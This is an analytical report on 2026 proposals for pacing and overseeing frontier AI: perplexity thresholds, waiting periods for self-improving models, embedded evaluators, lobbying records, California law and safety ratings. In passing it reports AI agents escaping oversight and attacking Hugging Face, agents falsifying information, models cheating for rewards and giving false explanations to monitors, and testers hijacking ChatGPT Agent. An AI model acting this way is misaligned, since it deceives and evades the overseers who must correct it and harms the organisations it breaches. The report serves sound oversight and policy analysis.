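The link between understanding and control is the weakest part of the argument. A passenger who knows nothing about engines can tell a taxi driver where to go and when to stop. A perfectly aligned AI would presumably also stop when told to, if its developers intended it to. But people might no longer know when to tell it to stop. If an AI recommended an interest rate for reasons no economist could follow, a central bank could still refuse, but it would be guessing. The argument is therefore much stronger for control of outcomes than for control of the system itself.

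It is also weaker where people can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it, as with a formal proof. Few political or economic decisions can be checked this way.

Altman and Brockman say only that such a system "may" be beyond control, so no single success in controlling one could refute them. But researchers can test on a small scale how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They could plant errors in a stronger model's work, ask a weaker model or a person without expertise to check it, and measure how many errors the supervisor catches at each gap. If supervisors kept catching nearly all the errors across very large gaps, there would be little reason to limit the gap. If their success collapsed at some point, that would support the argument and suggest where to put the limit. The essay cites no evidence of this kind.

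People could also lose control of AI that they fully understand. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can, even people with AI assistance. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to withdraw, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. For this to happen, the AI systems need only be better than the managers, not vastly beyond their understanding. A capability limit that allowed such systems would not prevent this loss of control.

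### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a single, poorly understood process, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to predict that data.

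A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The model's perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

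OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 in this example. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the abilities that Pachocki associates with each score. The table converts the scores assuming natural logarithms, as is usual. Its third column gives the probability that would produce the same score if the model assigned it to every correct token.

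| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
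| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | More such abilities, of unknown kinds |

The scores of the original ChatGPT and a model that settles open mathematical problems differ by only 0.23. Pachocki admits that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He also says OpenAI does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. This is a good reason to be cautious about entering that range, but it also means nobody can say what the highest safe score is.

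Pachocki is in a hurry because he thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in a short time, as soon as 2027. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. He attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up.

### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

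Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers use different test texts and training data, the score doesn't correspond to any useful task, written reasoning doesn't improve it, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. He expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

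Even on the same text, two equally good models can have different perplexity scores because they divide it into tokens differently. Suppose both give a line of code a total probability of 1/256. A model that divides the line into four tokens has a perplexity of 4, the fourth root of 256, while one that divides it into two has a perplexity of 16, the square root. Companies can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but their scores are comparable only if they all do so.

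This could matter even within OpenAI's own series. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports some concern that the published scores do not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That error would be more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

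Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. A model might assign a probability of 1% to the right answer to a difficult sum if it had to answer immediately, and 99% after working through the sum in writing. Perplexity measures only the immediate guess. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 has almost the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress since then came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal would have to measure such progress, and Altman and Brockman do not name them.

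Outsiders cannot check the published scores. OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which found no comparable figures from other developers. Keeping the code secret makes sense, because a model that had memorised it would score extremely well without being more intelligent. But OpenAI's code may be unusually easy for OpenAI's models to predict, especially if earlier models wrote some of it. A common limit would probably need an independent body to keep a secret text and test every company's models on it.

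A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right basis for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computers more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for those gains, whereas perplexity would reflect any that made the model a better predictor.

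### Monitorability as the first threshold

Altman and Brockman want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown. Pachocki suggests that developers could wait for a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be the limits on progress in the near term, according to his post in NDTV Profit.

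This is a sensible first condition because OpenAI already measures monitorability. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability, and whether Astra would have met the condition depends on whether the extra monitoring counts as a sufficient safeguard. Without a number for the threshold, outsiders can't even tell whether Astra is past it.

A model could also escape control despite being easy to monitor if staff misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's staff did when they found the agents' message board in June.

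### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. The last two would directly limit how fast capabilities grow.

Amodei distinguishes AI that helps people develop models from fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls such self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and thinks AI may soon be capable of it. He would therefore make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt.

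Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose one generation of models takes 180 days to build and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The times would be 180, 90, 45 days and so on, and any number of generations would fit within 360 days. In reality, limited computing power and slow experiments would interrupt this sequence, but the example shows why people might have no time to intervene. If each model must wait *w* days before it helps build its successor, at most 365/*w* generations a year can build on one another, or about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

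Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations of models a year. OpenAI's framework gives one generation every four weeks as an example of a Critical pace of self-improvement. Amodei's proposed law would prohibit a chain of models at that pace, but Anthropic's own rule would permit it.

At today's pace, either wait would set a developer back fairly little. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If Anthropic lost all that help for 14 days, it would fall behind by about a week, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would put it 30 to 45 days behind. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could go on using the previous model.

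The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model, so the difference between 14 and 90 days could be important. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took at least 84 to discover its earliest breach. The comparison is rough, because neither company was searching for those breaches at the time and a company could search much harder during a mandatory wait. Still, two weeks is very little time to find rare behaviour in a model.

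Anthropic's rule is stricter in one respect than the law Amodei wants. The rule covers any new model that advances the frontier, while the law, as Diario TI summarises it, would cover only a much more capable one. A company could avoid such a law by training a series of slightly better models and immediately using each one to build the next.

Amodei also wants authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to limits on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values for them.

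### What each company has done on its own

Anthropic wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as its own 14 days. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. The difference is easy to defend for now, because a company that waits alone risks its position, while a law would delay its rivals too, and because Amodei does not think today's models can build successors by themselves. This defence will weaken as models approach that ability, because 14 days would then be too short by Amodei's own reasoning, whether or not Congress has acted.

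Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The boundary is hard to draw, because a researcher who uses a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions may well learn how to make the next model more useful to customers. Amodei presents the 14-day rule as an experiment, so Anthropic has not promised to keep it.

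OpenAI has committed itself to less. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Pachocki had not suggested a starting date either, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Altman acknowledged that the idea was high-level and that "the details will matter a lot".

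OpenAI chose to publish its perplexity scores over time, even though they give competitors useful information, and other developers should do the same. But OpenAI could also have set itself a provisional limit, for example by promising not to train a model that scores below 0.70 until it had a better way to monitor one. It expects unknown abilities to appear at about that score. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before dealing with safety, and a limit based on its own code would not require scores to be comparable between companies.

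### Replies from critics and other companies

Researchers outside OpenAI mostly welcomed the scores, even if they doubted the measure. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as "very glad" that OpenAI had published them, and Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its test dataset is small.

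Amodei called the perplexity scores a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This does not mean he accepts a limit based on them. A week earlier, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) had found no sign that any other developer had agreed to Pachocki's plan.

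Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks the rules would favour the large companies that helped to write them. His worry about officials applies mainly to the power to block models, which would require them to use a lot of judgement. A fixed waiting period would leave them much less discretion, though an agency that could extend it indefinitely would have considerable power.

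Google was still speeding up. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Unlike a federal law, OpenAI's plan would restrain Google only if Google agreed to it.

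## Calls for outside oversight, and what the companies accept

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models. The plans had a lot in common, as Constantin reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

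Amodei and OpenAI disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. OpenAI had argued in June that federal tests should be mandatory but that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under that proposal, a company whose model did badly on the tests would still decide whether to deploy it, as it does today.

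OpenAI sounded more urgent by 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national rules and wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Six days later, at Dreamforce, Altman expressed confidence in both OpenAI and "our industry's ability — to do this safely". Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), used the word "police", which Altman did not use in that remark. He could trust his industry and still want the law to check it, but a politician who opposed regulation could have quoted him with approval.

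### The White House accord

President Trump did oppose it. On 29 September he unveiled a voluntary accord that six executives signed: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

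- technical controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reviewers' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no common auditor and no standard testing method.

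The accord falls well short of what the three leaders had asked for in the summer. It creates no body to set standards or restrict access to a dangerous model, and each company can choose its own auditor. The leaders could sign it without hypocrisy, because the president had refused to offer anything stronger and a weak agreement may lead to a better one. But a company's signature on it is poor evidence that the company would accept the powers in the summer plans. OpenAI has at least cited the accord as one reason for letting outside evaluators in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

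### Access, timing, publication and payment

An outside evaluator can learn little without access to a company's unreleased models. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. xAI and Microsoft did not take part.

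Companies have also voluntarily given government testers early access to some models, and this testing can find problems that a company's own staff miss. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. The testers first thought that the product's security made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's staff had not found this route.

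The second condition is time to test the model before the company itself starts using it. The summer plans all relied on tests before public release. Such tests would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was unreleased. METR had published its evaluation of the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, less than two weeks before the runs that led to the attack. In January 2025, METR had already argued that testing before deployment is not enough, because a model can be dangerous before it is deployed.

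OpenAI has been slow on this point. In July the Future of Life Institute told it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which implies that OpenAI had finished some of its testing only once staff were using the models widely. Lehane wrote in September that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI deployed it more broadly inside the company. This is an improvement, but he lists it among OpenAI's own safeguards and does not describe it as an outside check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves the matter to developers, who may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

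Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. In METR's pilot, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in later negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably delete the details of a training method from a report, but it has no similar reason to delete the conclusion that the method is unsafe.

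The last condition is that an evaluator's payment does not depend on the result. METR accepts free access to models but no payment for its risk assessments. It can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Most evaluators do not have that much funding. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

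Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Faculty may still do honest and useful work, but Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty's report is harsh.

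Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so even unpaid evaluators depend on the companies for an invitation. A regulator could fix this by assigning evaluators and collecting money from all the companies to pay them, but the accord provides for neither.

### What came of the September pledges

In September, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", which in Amodei's plan meant offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. The two companies have kept these promises to very different degrees.

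Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined deletions, which METR may dispute in public. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly stronger than it is, because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

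METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The last restriction could be important, because an evaluator without access to the architecture would have to infer a change like Astra's looped design from the model's behaviour.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another research group, will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will monitor training and help OpenAI's researchers find faults. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms at length, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

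| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Not stated | No veto; narrow deletions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Not stated | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert subversion and its detection | Four months | Two reports; deletions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
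| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a second study of monitoring still under discussion | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests used late in training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Will publish what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

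OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access than an employee has. thezvi points out that the agreements are short pilots that give evaluators no access to the company's internal messages and limit whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI admits that METR's study is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed.

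The biggest gap is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's failures before July included a misjudged alert and leaders who did not know what their own responders had found. Apollo and Transluce could do excellent work on the models without ever coming across such mistakes.

The agreements are a big improvement on what OpenAI allowed before. Apollo's six people will spend four months inside the company, a total of about 500 working days. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days on site in total. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, so extra time may be as valuable as extra access. thezvi hopes OpenAI will treat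 the pilots as a step toward what Altman promised. So far, Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case, but OpenAI has not kept its own.

### Lobbying records

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, leaders of all five companies signed an accord that asks for outside audits but has no legal force.

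Of the companies, Anthropic has acted most consistently with its leaders' statements. It endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, before California legislators passed it in September 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. Endorsing SB 53 was easy for Anthropic, since the law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already had a framework. Still, its competitors could have endorsed the bill just as easily.

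OpenAI's record is mixed. It did not endorse SB 53 while legislators were debating it, though Lehane says the company "has supported" the bill, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they met European or federal ones, and it welcomed SB 53 after he signed it. The company also sent subpoenas to several non-profits during its legal dispute with Musk, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that more groups had received them than people had realised. One recipient, Encode, had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

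In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two California bills: SB 813, which would designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. Both had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to help them there, though it could still have influenced the governor. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supports, but says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. That reason is plausible, and a company should be able to change its mind without anyone calling it insincere.

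Lehane also wrote that companies should give "prompt written notice" when their models break through another organisation's security and reach its protected data. On the day he published this, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for 29 days and had not told the Australian agency responsible. OpenAI emailed the agency the next day.

Brockman's political spending is harder to reconcile with his words. He is a founding donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that says it wants one national set of rules in place of many state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supported. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is evidence about him and not about company policy. But he signed the White House accord for OpenAI and co-wrote its November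 essay asking for common limits, and readers of that essay should know that he has also paid for a campaign against a sponsor of such rules. Such spending may achieve less than people fear. Transformer notes that there is little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that Leading the Future is modelled on, swung elections.

Google's case is less clear. Hassabis wanted outside testing and a body to set standards, yet in July the Future of Life Institute told both Google DeepMind and OpenAI to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. The institute's evidence predates Hassabis's plan, so its criticism is about Google's earlier positions, such as its opposition to SB 1047. A better test is whether Google now lobbies for what Hassabis proposed. The accord Pichai signed is much weaker than that proposal.

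Meta has its own super PACs and in 2025 refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Zuckerberg has rarely asked for strict regulation, so there is little conflict between his words and his company's conduct. Musk, by contrast, publicly backed SB 1047, but xAI took no public position on SB 53. In December 2025 xAI sued California over another law, which makes developers disclose their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That law has little to do with controlling AI, so someone who wants safety rules could still oppose it. xAI's silence on SB 53 is better evidence of a conflict between Musk's words and his company's conduct, because the bill was close to what he had supported.

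Microsoft's Suleyman has called for enforceable rules. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Many other guests did not sign either, so this doesn't show that Microsoft opposes oversight.

### Laws on safety statements and audits

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to what company leaders say. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

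This law does not cover most of what chief executives say about superintelligence. Nobody could prove that Altman was not "very confident", and a forecast is not false just because it turns out wrong. Factual claims about tests, monitoring or compliance are easier to check, but the law's threshold is high even there, since a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false statement about a breach like the one at Medicare might fall outside the law. The rule on frameworks has a different weakness, because a company whose framework leaves nearly everything to its own judgement can truthfully say that it complied.

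The duty to report incidents is also limited. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify under that provision. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could apply to some of the events of 2026, but OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about how much OpenAI's agents falsified.

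SB 53 does not require outside audits, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for them. Their value will depend on what the auditors check, because an audit that covers only procedure, like Anthropic's yearly review, would not show whether a company's decisions were sound.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law to sue OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He says the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem "identified by every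 major AI lab". The court has not yet tested the allegations.

Engadget reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. He refers to at least 80 incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it spends every day searching for more incidents. A court might count many more violations than incidents. Bonta also wants a judge to take away any profits from risky practices and order changes to how OpenAI works, which would cost the company far more.

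According to the complaint, OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). If this is true, OpenAI resisted a compulsory check while inviting voluntary ones. The suit also shows that voluntary disclosure can count against a company, because much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own incident reports. A rival that published nothing would have given Bonta less evidence. A law that made every developer report the same kinds of incident would remove this disadvantage, and OpenAI has asked for federal reporting rules.

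The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to what Amodei wants for an American agency, but they cover models on the European market. The Commission would find it much harder to apply them to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories in California.

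### What employees can and cannot reveal

Employees often know about a problem before any regulator or evaluator does, and companies have sometimes discouraged them from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms required departing staff to keep silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Altman later said OpenAI had removed those clauses so that employees could feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also urged Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to set up whistleblowing policies and publicise them.

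OpenAI's record came into question again in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. thezvi reports that all three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason for the firings was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence, and a company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Such fears can weaken an embedded evaluator's work even if the firings were justified, because staff may say less in interviews.

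SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are employed to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so the law gives no specific protection to a researcher who tells METR something that management wanted to keep secret.

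According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, so the letter had some support from management. It did not ask for an immediate pause, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, did (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

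On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources, some of whom wanted to stop training new models. The sources described models that learned to cheat for rewards as they became more capable, and that gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Some staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

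The report cannot show how common the view is, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. The sources also chose to remain anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. But their account agrees with what both companies have published about cheating, and with OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor. Neither company's reply contradicted it. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, responded that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly.

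Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reports that the companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The pre-release tests that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all asked for in the summer would not cover such a model, and the only outsiders who could examine it would be evaluators to whom the company had given access.

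## How outside groups have rated the companies

Several outside groups grade AI companies, mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Leading developers do fairly well when researchers check whether they have kept their promises or followed recommended policies, but much worse when experts judge whether their precautions are adequate. The best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, is mainly about adequacy.

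### How the institute produces its grades

For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, not including Microsoft. It groups the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain is the most closely related to control. Its four indicators cover a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

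The institute emailed a survey to the companies on 20 April, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. On 3 June it stopped collecting evidence and sent what it had to seven volunteer reviewers, including Stuart Russell, the machine learning researcher David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer grades the domains that fit their expertise and decides how much each indicator counts. In the existential safety domain, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means the company has no credible strategy.

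The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them twice. If *n*_*d* reviewers grade domain *d*, and reviewer *r* gives the grade *g*_*rd*, a company's overall score is

score = (1/6) × Σ_*d* [(1/*n*_*d*) × Σ_*r* *g*_*rd*].

All six domains count equally toward a company's overall grade. The current harms domain, which includes watermarking, privacy and military contracts, therefore counts as much as the company's plans for controlling a superintelligence.

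The table sets the summer grades beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Change in score | Existential safety, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | D | D |
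| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | F | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | F | F |
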